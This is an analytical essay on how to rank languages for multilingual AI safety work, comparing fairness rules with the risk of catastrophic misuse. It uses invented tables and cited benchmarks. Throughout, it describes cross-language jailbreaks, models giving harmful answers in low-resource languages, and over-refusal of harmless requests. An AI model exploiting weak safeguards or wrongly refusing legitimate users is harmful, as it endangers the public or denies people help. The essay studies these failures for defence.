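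Knowing a second language also protects people less than it seems to. When an OpenAI model recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers, they had no reason to ask again in English, because the advice looked fine. Someone who can follow the news in French may still be unable to describe a child's symptoms in it.

### Weighting speakers against languages

A ranking by any of these counts will keep small languages near the bottom, and a ranking that treats all languages alike will ignore how many people each one serves. Song, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *GlobalBench*, use a formula that allows anything in between. It comes from Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*. Each language gets a weight of

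weight = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

where n is the number of speakers and τ (tau) is a number from 0 to 1. If τ is 1, a language with 100 million speakers gets 100 times the weight of a language with 1 million. If τ is 0, both get the same weight. Song and colleagues use 0.4 to identify the most under-served languages, which makes the larger language count about six times as much as the smaller one.

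They also score how well the technology works in each language, as a share of the best possible performance. The world average is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the language's weight. For software that finds names of people and places in text, the average was 0.449 when languages were weighted by number of speakers (τ = 1) and 0.007 when they were weighted equally (τ = 0). The second average is so low because only 60 of the 6,671 languages had any results.

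The same method works for safeguards if the score measures protection, such as the share of risky requests that the model handles properly. A language's priority is then n^τ × (1 − score). Suppose the model scores 0.95 in Spanish and 0.60 in Hausa (invented figures), and n is the number of native speakers in millions. With τ at 1, Spanish gets 487 × 0.05, or 24.4, and Hausa gets 58 × 0.40, or 23.2. With τ at 0.4, Spanish gets 0.6 and Hausa gets 2.0.

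Even with τ at 0.4, the languages that Song and colleagues found most under-served were large ones: Mandarin, Western Punjabi and Wu Chinese for finding names, and Portuguese, Japanese and Urdu for answering questions from a text. The results are from 2023 and cover only submitted datasets, but they suggest that a developer with a modest fairness budget should first look for languages with tens of millions of speakers that the usual test sets leave out.

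Song and colleagues acknowledge that they count only native speakers, which would give Swahili very little weight. They also score a language as zero if it has no test data. Applied to safeguards, this rule would put every untested language at the top of the list, which would usefully encourage testing but would not be a good way to estimate danger.

### What each fairness rule would fund

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, asked how to choose between two multilingual models when neither is better in every language. Researchers usually pick the one with the higher average. XLM-R had the highest average on all nine tasks of one benchmark, but on three of them its lowest score in any language was below that of another model, MMTE. On one of these tasks, labelling parts of speech, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE 72.3, but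 their lowest scores were 15.9 and 43.1. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend that researchers state which principle of fairness they are using, since the choice can determine which model ranks first.

Their principles can be adapted to choosing languages. In this invented example, every user makes one risky request a year, and hardening costs the same in each language.

| Language | Users | Harmful answers now | Harmful answers after hardening | Harmful answers avoided per year |
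|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | 4% | 2% | 1,000,000 |
| B | 10 million | 12% | 5% | 700,000 |
| C | 1 million | 30% | 10% | 200,000 |
| D | 100,000 | 40% | 35% | 5,000 |

The utilitarian rule is to prevent the most total harm for the money, which means starting with A and continuing with B, C and D. Its drawback is that C's speakers, who get a harmful answer to nearly a third of their risky requests, have to wait until the developer has finished with A and B, which are already much safer.

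The opposite approach is to help the worst-off language first, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The developer would start with D. But D would still be the worst-off language after hardening, at 35%, so the next round of money would go to D as well. C would have to wait until D got below 30%, which might never happen. Choudhury and Deshpande add a tie-breaker that compares options on the second-worst language when they leave the worst equally badly off. Under this rule, C would get money only if further spending on D achieved nothing.

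They also advise checking outliers before applying any rule, because an extreme score may come from an unreliable test set. This matters most for a worst-off-first ranking, where one bad test can decide which language comes first. Mistranslated requests, like those in MultiJail, could easily make a test unreliable.

Choudhury and Deshpande give a good argument for worst-off-first. If nobody knows how much weight each language should get, a cautious planner might choose whatever does best under the least favourable weights, and they show that this leads to the same choice as worst-off-first. Language D's weight is hard to set, for example, because it may have 100,000 users today and several million in three years. Attackers who switch languages are a more extreme case, because they put all the weight on the weakest language.

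A third rule gives extra weight to the worse-off without giving them absolute priority. Philosophers usually call this prioritarianism, though Choudhury and Deshpande also use the word for worst-off-first. For example, a developer could value each avoided harmful answer in proportion to the language's current rate, so that one in B (12%) is worth three in A (4%). Measured in avoided harmful answers in A, hardening B is then worth 2.1 million, C 1.5 million, A 1 million and D 50,000, so B comes first. If the developer weights by the square of the rate instead, C comes first. There is no neutral way to choose between the two weightings, but a developer can publish the one it used.

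The last rule sets the same minimum level of safety for every language. Suppose no supported language may have a rate of harmful answers above 15%. A and B are already within that limit, so the developer hardens C, whose rate falls to 10%. D can't meet the limit, and the developer can use what is left on A and B. If the limit were 10%, B would also need hardening. The Forum's suggestion of a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages is a rule of this kind, but it doesn't give a number.

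A developer could also meet the minimum in D by refusing every medical question in it. D's speakers would be safer from bad advice but would get no help. Similarly, a developer could achieve full equality by making the model worse in English. Choudhury and Deshpande reject equal accuracy as a goal in itself because insisting on it can mean picking a model that is worse overall. A minimum for safety therefore needs a second minimum for usefulness, such as a limit on over-refusal.

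All of these rules change if the unit is a language rather than a person. In the example, hardening lowers the rate by 20 percentage points in C, 7 in B, 5 in D and 2 in A. If every language counts once, maximizing the total improvement therefore means starting with C and finishing with A. Choudhury and Deshpande treat languages as the unit because benchmarks measure performance by language, but they point out that performance in a language is not the same as usefulness to its speakers. For harm, counting people makes more sense, because people are the ones who get hurt. The main argument for counting languages is that neglect may make them decline. Joshi and colleagues warn that a lack of technology could draw speakers of the least-resourced languages towards the best-resourced ones.

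Choudhury and Deshpande describe a view of fairness under which a gap between languages is acceptable if it reflects how much work people have put into each language, but not if it comes from features of the language itself. This view fits safeguards poorly. Hausa has few refusal examples because nobody paid for them, and the Hausa speakers who get bad answers as a result had no say in that.

### The arguments for spending on equity

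Cohere, a company that builds multilingual models, made one of the earlier cases for spending on equity. In *Translating Safety*, Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) argue that English-centred safety work puts speakers of other languages at greater risk and lets people get past a model's safeguards by using those languages. They recommend working on many languages throughout training, reporting which languages a model covers, and paying annotators who know the languages and cultures involved.

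They also claim that including more languages in safety work can improve safety everywhere. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful requests and label each harm as "global" (recognised by people everywhere) or "local" (dependent on a particular culture or history). Training a model on local harms also reduced global ones. If this holds generally, money spent on fairness also improves security. But "global" here means widely recognised, not mass-casualty, so the result is weak evidence about weapons.

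Lucas and colleagues, in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, base their argument more directly on justice. They describe a "dual curse" in which models are both more dangerous and less useful in low-resource languages. Their main figures come from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 35% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and 1% in English. It followed instructions about 80% of the time in low-resource languages and nearly always in English. Lucas and colleagues also report that people who write in non-Latin scripts can pay up to 5.6 times as much for the same exchange, so some users pay more and are less well protected.

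The most vivid example from Lucas and colleagues is from Indonesia. A model wrote material in Javanese that echoed the rhetoric around the mass killings of 1965–66, though it refused the same request in English. When a Javanese-speaking student asked about the killings, the model declined to help, but it gave a thoughtful answer to someone asking in English. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the people affected should help define what counts as harm, and that developers should report both resistance to attacks and wrongful refusals. They see the gap between languages as a continuation of colonial hierarchies of knowledge, but readers who do not share that view can still accept both recommendations.

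The evidence in their paper needs some care. The introduction attributes the Javanese behaviour to GPT-5 but cites Shen's study, which predates GPT-5, and a later passage attributes it to GPT-4. They also argue that safety training added after a model has learned its languages cannot work well in low-resource languages, because the models that score answers during that training do no better than chance in those languages. They propose teaching safety earlier, in pre-training, and cite a 78–89% reduction in harmful answers. Peppin and colleagues report the same figure for Cohere's Aya model, but from later fine-tuning. The figure therefore looks like evidence that later training can work, though Peppin and colleagues say the fine-tuning lowered the general quality of the answers.

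In *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, Olofsson (2026) doubts that more coverage is the right goal. She argues that companies and governments treat inclusion as adding datasets and raising benchmark scores, while the people who speak the languages have little say over who collects the data, how they label it and what they use it for. She wants communities to have the authority to decide, not just to be consulted. Her model is Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers whose principles include community ownership of language data.

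Olofsson's argument also applies to the ranking. A developer that applies a fairness formula to Hausa is still deciding for Hausa speakers what they need most. They might prefer better health advice to better refusals, or might not want an outside company to collect their data. She observes that no major jurisdiction stops a company from deploying a high-risk system that is reliable in one language and unreliable in another. Communities that disagree with a developer's priorities therefore have few ways to change them.

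The weakness of her proposal is that a community of 94 million people has no single representative. Masakhane's members are researchers and may have different priorities from farmers or nurses. A developer could partly solve this by asking several groups and publishing their disagreements.

### Why speaker numbers say little about mass harm

The harm from everyday misuse grows with the number of people who ask an AI for harmful help. The harm from a biological attack does not, and its victims could be anywhere. Chemical attacks are more local, and their victims may well speak the attacker's language, but the number of deaths depends on the weapon and where it is used.

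Speaker numbers could be a rough guide to how many attackers use a language. If one person in 10 million were willing and able to attempt a catastrophic attack, there would be about 118 among Mandarin speakers and nine among Hausa speakers. But the share is unlikely to be the same everywhere, many of these people will not use the model, and some will write in another language. A developer with any information about threat actors should rely on that rather than on speaker numbers.

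This also changes what fairness means for catastrophic misuse. Hardening Hausa against bad medical advice mainly benefits Hausa speakers, whereas hardening it against help with biological weapons protects everyone who might have been a victim, most of whom speak no Hausa. Hausa speakers have no special claim to that second kind of protection. A developer that chose languages for CBRN work because their speakers were under-served would give those speakers a benefit they share with the whole world, and the money might help them more if spent on everyday safety.

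### What small languages cost

The case against spreading money evenly is strongest for very small languages, because tests, translators and refusal examples cost about as much for a language with 10,000 speakers as for one with 10 million. Joshi and colleagues' six resource classes show how quickly the cost per speaker rises as languages get smaller. The last column assumes, for illustration, that hardening costs $1 million per language.

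| Class | Languages | Speakers | Average speakers per language | Cost per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Winners) | 7 | 2.5 billion | 360 million | under $0.01 |
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | 89 million | $0.01 |
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | 39 million | $0.03 |
| 2 | 19 | 300 million | 16 million | $0.06 |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | 4.5 million | $0.22 |
| 0 (Left-Behinds) | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 460,000 | $2.19 |

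Classes 0 and 1 have about the same number of speakers, but covering class 0 would cost about ten times as much. It would also achieve less, because class 0 languages have almost no digital text, so models work too poorly in them for many people to use. In 2020, Joshi and colleagues called bringing these languages into the digital world a "probably impossible effort", though some of the languages have probably moved to a higher class since.

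The cost argument is much weaker for classes 1 and 2, which together have 241 languages and 1.3 billion speakers. Class 1 included Bhojpuri, which has 53 million speakers, and the cost of covering 7,000 languages is not a good reason to leave it out. Languages within a class also differ in size, so a developer could reach most of the speakers by starting with the few dozen largest languages.

Lucas and colleagues would reply that deciding by cost per person produced the gap, since teams will rationally underinvest in small languages unless someone requires multilingual safety. An equal minimum is one way to write that requirement, provided its cost stays reasonable. For class 0 languages, the minimum might be to warn users that the developer has not tested the model in their language and point them to a language it has tested.

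### The objection to treating a language as a security hole

A developer may start paying attention to a language only because attackers could use it. The resulting work benefits the whole world, but its drawbacks fall mostly on the language's speakers. Stricter safeguards mean more wrongful refusals, as *ROK-FORTRESS* found in Korean for some models. A nursing student in Kano who asks in Hausa how anthrax spreads may be refused an answer that a student in London would get. If investigators also review a larger share of conversations in languages with little traffic, ordinary Hausa speakers will have less privacy than English speakers.

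Lucas and colleagues count at least 22 countries that require automated content moderation and warn that governments can use the same systems for censorship. A classifier that screens Hausa text for weapons content would need retraining before it could screen for dissent, but the team, the data and the access to conversations would already be in place. Olofsson's complaint about extraction also applies, because a security project would collect a community's language data for a purpose the community did not choose.

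These objections do not show that a developer should leave a dangerous gap open. Hausa speakers would be among the victims of a pandemic too, and a security budget may be the only one large enough to pay for native-speaking testers in some languages. But security work won't necessarily reduce everyday harm. Peppin and colleagues found that training on local harms helped with global ones, and a developer who starts with weapons would be relying on training on global harms to help with local ones.

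A developer can check whether hardening a language makes its speakers worse off for the sake of other people's safety by measuring, before and after, how often the model gives harmful everyday advice in that language and how often it refuses harmless requests. If the rate of harmful advice stays the same while refusals of harmless requests rise, the speakers are worse off in daily use and have a reasonable claim to some of the budget for things they want.

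Giving community representatives a say over the security work itself is harder. They can review medical questions or a list of slurs, but a developer can't show them the CBRN test items and may not want to disclose which gaps it has found. They would have to judge a classifier by its effect on harmless requests, which they could test themselves.

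## Whether risk and fairness produce different lists

A ranking based on the risk of catastrophic misuse will usually differ from one based on fairness, though a few languages can be near the top of both. Developers don't publish the figures that would identify those languages for a real model, so the example below uses invented ones.

### Five languages, four orders

Suppose a model supports English and five other languages, and each user makes one risky everyday request a year, such as a question about a medicine or self-harm. The everyday unsafe-answer rate is the share of those requests that get a harmful answer. The useful-bypass rate applies to people who want help with a catastrophic attack.

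| Language (invented figures) | Users | Everyday unsafe-answer rate | Useful-bypass rate | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 million | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| B | 100 million | 3% | 4% | 40% |
| C | 60 million | 12% | 10% | 1% |
| D | 5 million | 25% | 2.5% | 0% |
| E | 150 million | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| English | – | 2% | 2% | 50% |

If hardening a language brings both of its rates down to the English level, only the excess over English matters. In A, the everyday excess is 3 percentage points on 300 million requests a year, or 9 million extra harmful answers. In B, attackers make 4,000 of every 10,000 attack requests, and an excess of 2 percentage points gives them 80 extra useful answers.

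| Language | Total harm: extra harmful answers a year | Worst-off first: everyday points above English | Attackers who stay in their language: extra useful answers per 10,000 requests | Switching attackers: useful-bypass points above English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 million | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1.0 million | 1 | 80 | 2 |
| C | 6.0 million | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 1.15 million | 23 | 0 | 0.5 |
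| E | 7.5 million | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Order | A E C D B | D C E A B | B E C A D | C E B A D |

C and E rank in the top three under all four rules, so a developer with money for three languages would harden both and would only have to decide whether the third should be A, B or D. C and E rank high because the model is competent in them, their safeguards are weak against both kinds of harm, and they have a fair number of users.

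D and B can each move from one end of the list to the other when the developer ranks by risk instead of fairness. D comes first if the developer starts with the worst-off speakers, because the model's everyday answers are worst in it. It comes last against either kind of attacker, because no attackers use it and the model writes it too badly to give them much help. B is last on both everyday orders because its speakers already get nearly the same protection as English speakers. It comes first against attackers who stay in their own language because 40% of them write in it.

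The agreement on C is fragile. Only 1% of attackers use C, so in the third order it leads A by just 8 extra useful answers to 5. If 9% of attackers used A, rather than 5%, A would replace C in the top three.

The two rankings based on everyday harm, total harm and worst-off-first, also disagree with each other. They put only four of the ten possible pairs of languages in the same order, while worst-off-first and the ranking for switching attackers agree on five.

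### When the weakest safeguards matter for both reasons

An attacker who can switch languages looks for the one with the weakest safeguards. A fairness rule that puts the worst-off language first starts with the same one, as long as "weakest" is defined the same way for both. Without D, the fairness rule gives the order C, E, A, B, and the order for switching attackers is C, E, B, A, so the two differ only in the last two places.

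Older results made the two goals look almost identical. Lucas and colleagues report that in Shen's study, GPT-4 gave harmful answers at rates of 38% in Igbo, 34% in Javanese, 32% in Hausa and 28% in Kamba, a Kenyan language. If GPT-4's 80% success rate on ordinary instructions is a fair guide to how many of those answers were usable, the rates of usable harmful answers would be between 22% and 30%, still far above the rate in English. Fairness and security would then rank the four languages in the same order.

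Newer models fit this pattern less well. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in English and in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. The models refused 78.1% of harmful requests in English and 62.7% in the African languages, but the share of harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Most of the missing refusals became deflections, which rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. A deflection neither refuses nor helps, usually because the model has misunderstood. Ordinary speakers of these languages therefore get poor service, but attackers have very little reason to switch to them.

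Models vary widely around the average. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful answers rose from 13.9% in English to 32.6% in the African languages, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 10.9% to 7.5%. A developer might therefore need to harden Hausa or Yoruba against attackers who switch languages in its small model but not in its large one. Small differences in these figures mean little, because the automated judge agreed with native speakers on only 65% of the answers they checked (80% in Swahili and 57% in Amharic).

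Human graders found the same problem in Nigeria's languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet et al., 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged separately whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the question. Refusal rates reached 69% in English but fell as low as 0% in Yoruba, mostly because the models had not understood the requests. Aya 101, which Cohere trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful answers was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. Yoruba is therefore like D for Aya 101 and like C for GPT-4o Mini.

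*AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, classes answers like Aya's as "incidental non-assistance due to low quality" and does not count them as safe behaviour. D should be treated the same way, because the protection may not outlast the current model. Akinode and colleagues compared Grok-3 with the later Grok-4.3 on requests set in African contexts. In Amharic, deflections fell from 50.2% to 27.4%, but harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Harmful answers fell in English and in the other five African languages with results for both models. Grok's safeguards had therefore probably improved in general, but in Amharic the model's better understanding of the requests probably outweighed that improvement.

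*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that read images, and calls the apparent safety "robustness-by-failure". Attack success rates were low in several low-resource languages, but the models rarely refused. Successful attacks increased in several languages when the requests were easier to understand.

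Models that understand a language better do not always give more harmful answers in it. Akinode and colleagues also wrote requests that mixed an African language with English, as many speakers do. The models deflected much less often, but on average they gave slightly fewer harmful answers because they refused more. Whether a language moves from D's position to C's when the model improves depends on whether the model's refusals in that language improve too.

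In the example, if a quarter of weapons requests get through in D, only one in ten of the answers is usable now. A model that made half of those answers usable would raise D's useful-bypass rate to 12.5% and move D from last to first in the ranking for attackers who switch languages.

Some languages may already have made that move in commercial models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested whether models would fetch a web page for a harmful request and what they then wrote. In four closed models, 17.7% of harmful requests in English ended in a harmful answer, compared with 28.2% to 55.3% in other languages. These models accepted about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but accepted 73.3% of harmful requests in Igbo and 39.1% in English. The harmful-answer measure is close to the useful-bypass rate, but it doesn't show whether an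 answer would help an attacker more than a search engine would.

### Where the harms themselves differ

Even in a language the model writes well, safeguards can be strong against one kind of harm and weak against another. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that high-resource languages tended to be safer for ordinary requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks, possibly because a model fluent in a language is also better at following a jailbreak's instructions. Language B has this pattern, with a lower everyday rate than A but a higher useful-bypass rate. A developer who tested only with ordinary requests would put B at the bottom of the list and miss the reason to harden it.

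Everyday harm can also happen without a harmful request. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that existing safety benchmarks mostly check whether a model refuses, so they miss cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. A model might accept that a herbal remedy can replace insulin and advise on the dose. Refusal training on weapons questions is unlikely to prevent this.

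Many everyday harms are also local. Anyanwu and colleagues wrote 228 of their 400 requests specifically for Nigeria. In Nigerian Pidgin, the models did worst on ethnic and cultural stereotypes, giving harmful answers to 44% of those requests. A team that hardened models against Pidgin requests about nerve agents would have no reason to look at stereotypes.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measured how much local content matters. They turned 200 English requests into templates, translated these into 59 languages, and filled the gaps with either general terms or real local groups, events and institutions. When the wording was otherwise the same, the two versions drew out harmful answers about equally often. But both versions drew out only 40% to 45% of the harmful behaviours that at least one of them did. Translated English tests therefore miss many local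 failures even when the average rate of harmful answers looks right. This probably matters less for weapons, because the chemistry is the same everywhere.

The two kinds of hardening overlap somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse others, so better refusals on everyday requests may well help against attackers. A developer would have to measure how much they help in a particular language.

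### Comparing real lists

At least rough lists exist for three of the four orders. The table below leaves out English and compares Ethnologue's largest languages by total speakers, the languages in AI companies' threat reports, and the language families in which Welo Data measured the highest rates of unsafe answers.

| Ground | Languages |
|---|---|
| Most speakers | Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic, French, Bengali, Portuguese, Indonesian, Urdu |
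| Threat reports | Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian, French, Ukrainian, Arabic |
| Highest rates of unsafe answers | Niger-Congo languages, such as Swahili and Yoruba, and Nilo-Saharan languages, such as Luo and Kanuri |

Chinese, French and Arabic are among the largest languages and also appear in the companies' threat reports. Only Chinese is a firm overlap, because the reports don't make clear whether the French and Arabic speakers wrote to the models in those languages. A slightly longer list of large languages would add Russian, which attackers have certainly used. No language in the first two rows belongs to either of the two families in the third.

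The lack of overlap with the third row would suggest that risk and fairness point in different directions, but the data are too rough for a firm conclusion, partly because Welo Data ranked language families and a developer has to choose individual languages. Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If 10% of answers in a low-resource Indo-European language were unsafe, the odds would be 1 to 9, and raising them by 60% to 90% would make about 15% to 17% of answers unsafe. That is a real gap, but the differences between languages in the same family could easily be larger.

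*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Yoruba is the only Niger-Congo language of the five. The rates for Belarusian and Tajik are far apart, although both languages are Indo-European. Tajik is closely related to Persian but written in Cyrillic, so a developer who adds Persian because of the threat reports has a good reason to test Tajik as well.

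Another problem is the kind of harm tested. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer* lists categories including hate, self-harm, violence and misinformation. The study used 210,000 model-prompt pairs across ten models and 79 languages, or about 266 prompts per model in each language if they were spread evenly. This is decent evidence for a worst-off-first list but weak evidence about attackers, who need answers on subjects that developers protect with extra classifiers.

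No public list seems to exist for attackers who switch languages. Making one would require useful-bypass rates for CBRN or cyber requests in many languages, and the closest thing, *ROK-FORTRESS*, covers only English and Korean. A developer could produce a list internally, but it would apply only to the model it had tested. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1, an open model, gave harmful answers to none of their English requests and to 13.7% of the translated ones on average. For Llama 3.3, another open model, the rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. An attacker would therefore have reason to leave English with Olmo but would usually be better off staying in English with Llama. Gemma 4's rate fell in translation on one of their two test sets (from 6.5% to 4.2%) and rose on the other (from 0.8% to 3.2%), so even for a single model the direction can depend on the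 requests.

French is the only language with some evidence for prioritizing it on every ground. It is one of the largest languages, two cyber operators in the threat reports speak it, and one of the three agents Talokar and colleagues tested was more vulnerable in French than in English.

Languages like C and E, which have tens of millions of speakers, a competent model and weak refusals, are harder to find in public data. Hausa is a plausible candidate for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 34 of 100 requests translated directly into Hausa, and to 2 of 100 in English. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 3 harmful answers in Hausa and 2 in English.

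### Adding up weighted scores

A weighted sum is the usual way to combine criteria, but these four have different units, so the developer first has to put them on a common scale. In the next table, the language with the largest excess on each criterion scores 100, and the others score proportionally, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Language | Total harm | Worst-off first | Attackers who stay | Switching attackers | Sum, equal weights | Sum, worst-off counted twice | Sum, attackers who stay counted twice |
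|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 13 | 6 | 13 | 132 | 145 | 138 |
| B | 11 | 4 | 100 | 25 | 140 | 144 | 240 |
| C | 67 | 43 | 10 | 100 | 220 | 263 | 230 |
| D | 13 | 100 | 0 | 6 | 119 | 219 | 119 |
| E | 83 | 22 | 15 | 38 | 158 | 180 | 173 |

With equal weights, the order is C, E, B, A, D. Doubling the weight on worst-off-first gives C, D, E, A, B, which moves D from last to second and B from third to last. Doubling the weight on attackers who stay in their language gives B, C, E, A, D. C is first or second each time, but the places of B and D depend almost entirely on a weight that the developer has to make up.

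Scaling to the top score can also reverse the order of two languages when a third is removed. Suppose the developer counts worst-off-first twice, hardens B and takes it off the list. B had set the scale for attackers who stay. With B gone, E has the highest excess there, and its score on that criterion rises from 15 to 100. This raises E's total from 180 to 265, above D's, which is still 219, although nothing about D or E has changed.

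A developer can avoid this by keeping the real units and stating how many everyday harmful answers it counts as equal to one useful answer to an attacker. Suppose attackers make 10,000 requests a year. Hardening A prevents 9 million everyday harmful answers and 5 useful answers to attackers, while hardening B prevents 1 million everyday harmful answers and 80 useful answers to attackers. Hardening B is worth more if preventing one useful answer to an attacker is worth more than preventing about 107,000 everyday harmful answers (8 million divided by 75).

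That may not be as much as it sounds. If one in 10,000 useful answers led to an attack that killed 1,000 people, each answer would cause a tenth of a death on average. About 100,000 everyday harmful answers would cause the same harm if one in a million led to a death. Nobody knows either probability to within a factor of ten, and an exchange rate ten times lower would move B from first to fourth on these two criteria. Stating the exchange rate at least lets people see what they disagree about, which a weight of 1 or 2 on a scaled score does not.

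### A minimum for every language, then a ranking

A developer could instead set limits that every language has to meet, and rank languages only to allocate the money left over. Suppose the limits are 10% for the everyday unsafe-answer rate and 4% for the useful-bypass rate. C breaks both limits, D breaks the first, and E breaks the second. All three get hardened, and ranking matters only for fourth place, which goes to A if the developer ranks by total harm and to B if it ranks by attackers.

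Limits suit the two goals that depend on the weakest language. An attacker who switches languages does best in the one with the highest useful-bypass rate, so limiting that rate limits what this attacker can get. An everyday limit protects the worst-off speakers in the same way. Neither limit accounts for how many people are involved. B can stay at exactly 4% even though 40% of attackers write in it, so a developer who thinks most attackers stay in their own language would need to rank B separately.

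The required list also depends on where the limits are set. Lowering the useful-bypass limit from 4% to 3% would add B, while raising the everyday limit from 10% to 30% would remove D. If the developer can afford to harden only two languages, C comes first because it breaks both limits, but the limits don't determine whether D or E should be second.

A limit can also reduce usefulness more for some speakers than for others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures this as Safety Cost, which is how often a judge prefers an answer from a model without safety training to one from a model with it. According to the paper, much of this loss comes from training methods designed mainly around English. It recommends reaching a given level of safety with the loss spread evenly across languages. A developer could report Safety Cost next to each limit, which would show, for example, whether D met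 the everyday limit but lost far more usefulness than English did.

### Separate budgets

The developer's last option is to split the money between catastrophic misuse and everyday harm, with a separate language ranking, tests and staff for each. One reason to do this is that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluations of CBRN and advanced cyber risks should measure uplift, not just whether the model followed its policy. An everyday safety team doesn't need to measure uplift, but it does need to test for harms such as ethnic slurs, which a biosecurity team has no particular reason to cover.

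Suppose a developer has money for four hardening projects, split evenly between security and everyday harm. If the security budget follows the order for switching attackers, it pays for C and E. If the everyday budget starts with the worst-off, it pays for D and C. C then gets both kinds of work, and A and B get none. If the developer moves one project from everyday harm to security, it hardens C, E and B against attackers and D against everyday harm. If it moves one the other way, it hardens only C against attackers, and D, C and E against everyday harm.

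Splitting the budget is as much a value judgement as choosing weights, but its consequences are easier to see. D's lack of attackers can't offset its bad medical answers, and B's good everyday answers can't offset the number of attackers who write in it. Speakers can also have more say over the everyday budget, since its tests are not secret.

The main disadvantage is duplication. Both teams working on C need translators, native-speaking graders and a set of harmless requests to check for over-refusal. They could share most of these, though not the weapons questions. A government security institute and a foundation that funds language equity may already be budgeting separately without comparing their lists. They would save money by comparing lists before either hires anyone, and a language on both lists would be a good place to start.

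## What to fund once the languages are ranked

Safety training in some languages may also protect others, so hardening the ranked languages one at a time, in order, would be slow and possibly wasteful. A developer would benefit from finding out early how far protection spreads, because that determines whether to fund 30 small projects or one large one.

Cross-lingual transfer looks better for separate classifiers that screen text than for the model's own refusals. But most of the evidence for classifiers comes from translated tests, and some comes from companies describing their own products.

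### Guard classifiers trained on a few languages

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, trained a guard classifier, a small model that labels text as safe or unsafe, on 13 languages and present it as covering 100. To choose the 13, they translated the MultiJail requests into the 100 languages that the language model XLM-R had learned from, fed the translations to XLM-R, and averaged the internal numbers it produced for each language. They grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters and picked one or two languages with plenty of text from each. They then translated about 30,000 English safety examples into the chosen languages and trained the guard on the result. The theory is that a guard trained on one language in a cluster will also work for the others.

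The main tests covered the 13 training languages and 11 others, including Hausa, Javanese, Marathi and Pashto. Bansal and Mishra report that their guard beat others of its size and was competitive with guards at least five times as large. This is decent evidence for those 24 languages, but applying it to the other 76 is an extrapolation. Machine translation produced both the training examples and the non-English tests, so the guard may do well on translated Hausa partly because the translation resembles the English original.

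Two other teams report similar results. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA guard that was trained on nine languages and performed about as well in languages it had not seen, so the team counts more than 20 as supported. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak detector built from only 3,471 examples in 11 languages. Its F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, was 98.5 out of 100 overall and averaged 97.1 in languages outside its training set.

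Scores that high may partly reflect easy tests. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler detector that needs no training. It stores 13,811 harmful English prompts as embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together whatever their language. The detector blocks any request whose embedding is close enough to a stored one. On a test set full of standard jailbreak wordings, where guessing would score 0.5, it scored 0.99 in English and about 0.85 to 0.88 in Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

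On a more varied test set, the scores in those three languages dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63, but the English score was also only 0.62. When limited to flagging at most 1% of harmless requests, the detector caught 3.3% of the harmful ones in English and 4.5% to 6.4% in the other languages. The main weakness was therefore the method, not the language. A developer who gets a poor result in Arabic should check the English result before paying for Arabic data.

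### Refusals inside the model

In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to extend refusals across languages in Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023. Their method pushes the model's internal activations towards a harmful answer and trains it to refuse anyway. They trained on English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, one language at a time, adding some ordinary conversation each time to keep the model useful. They held out Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese for testing.

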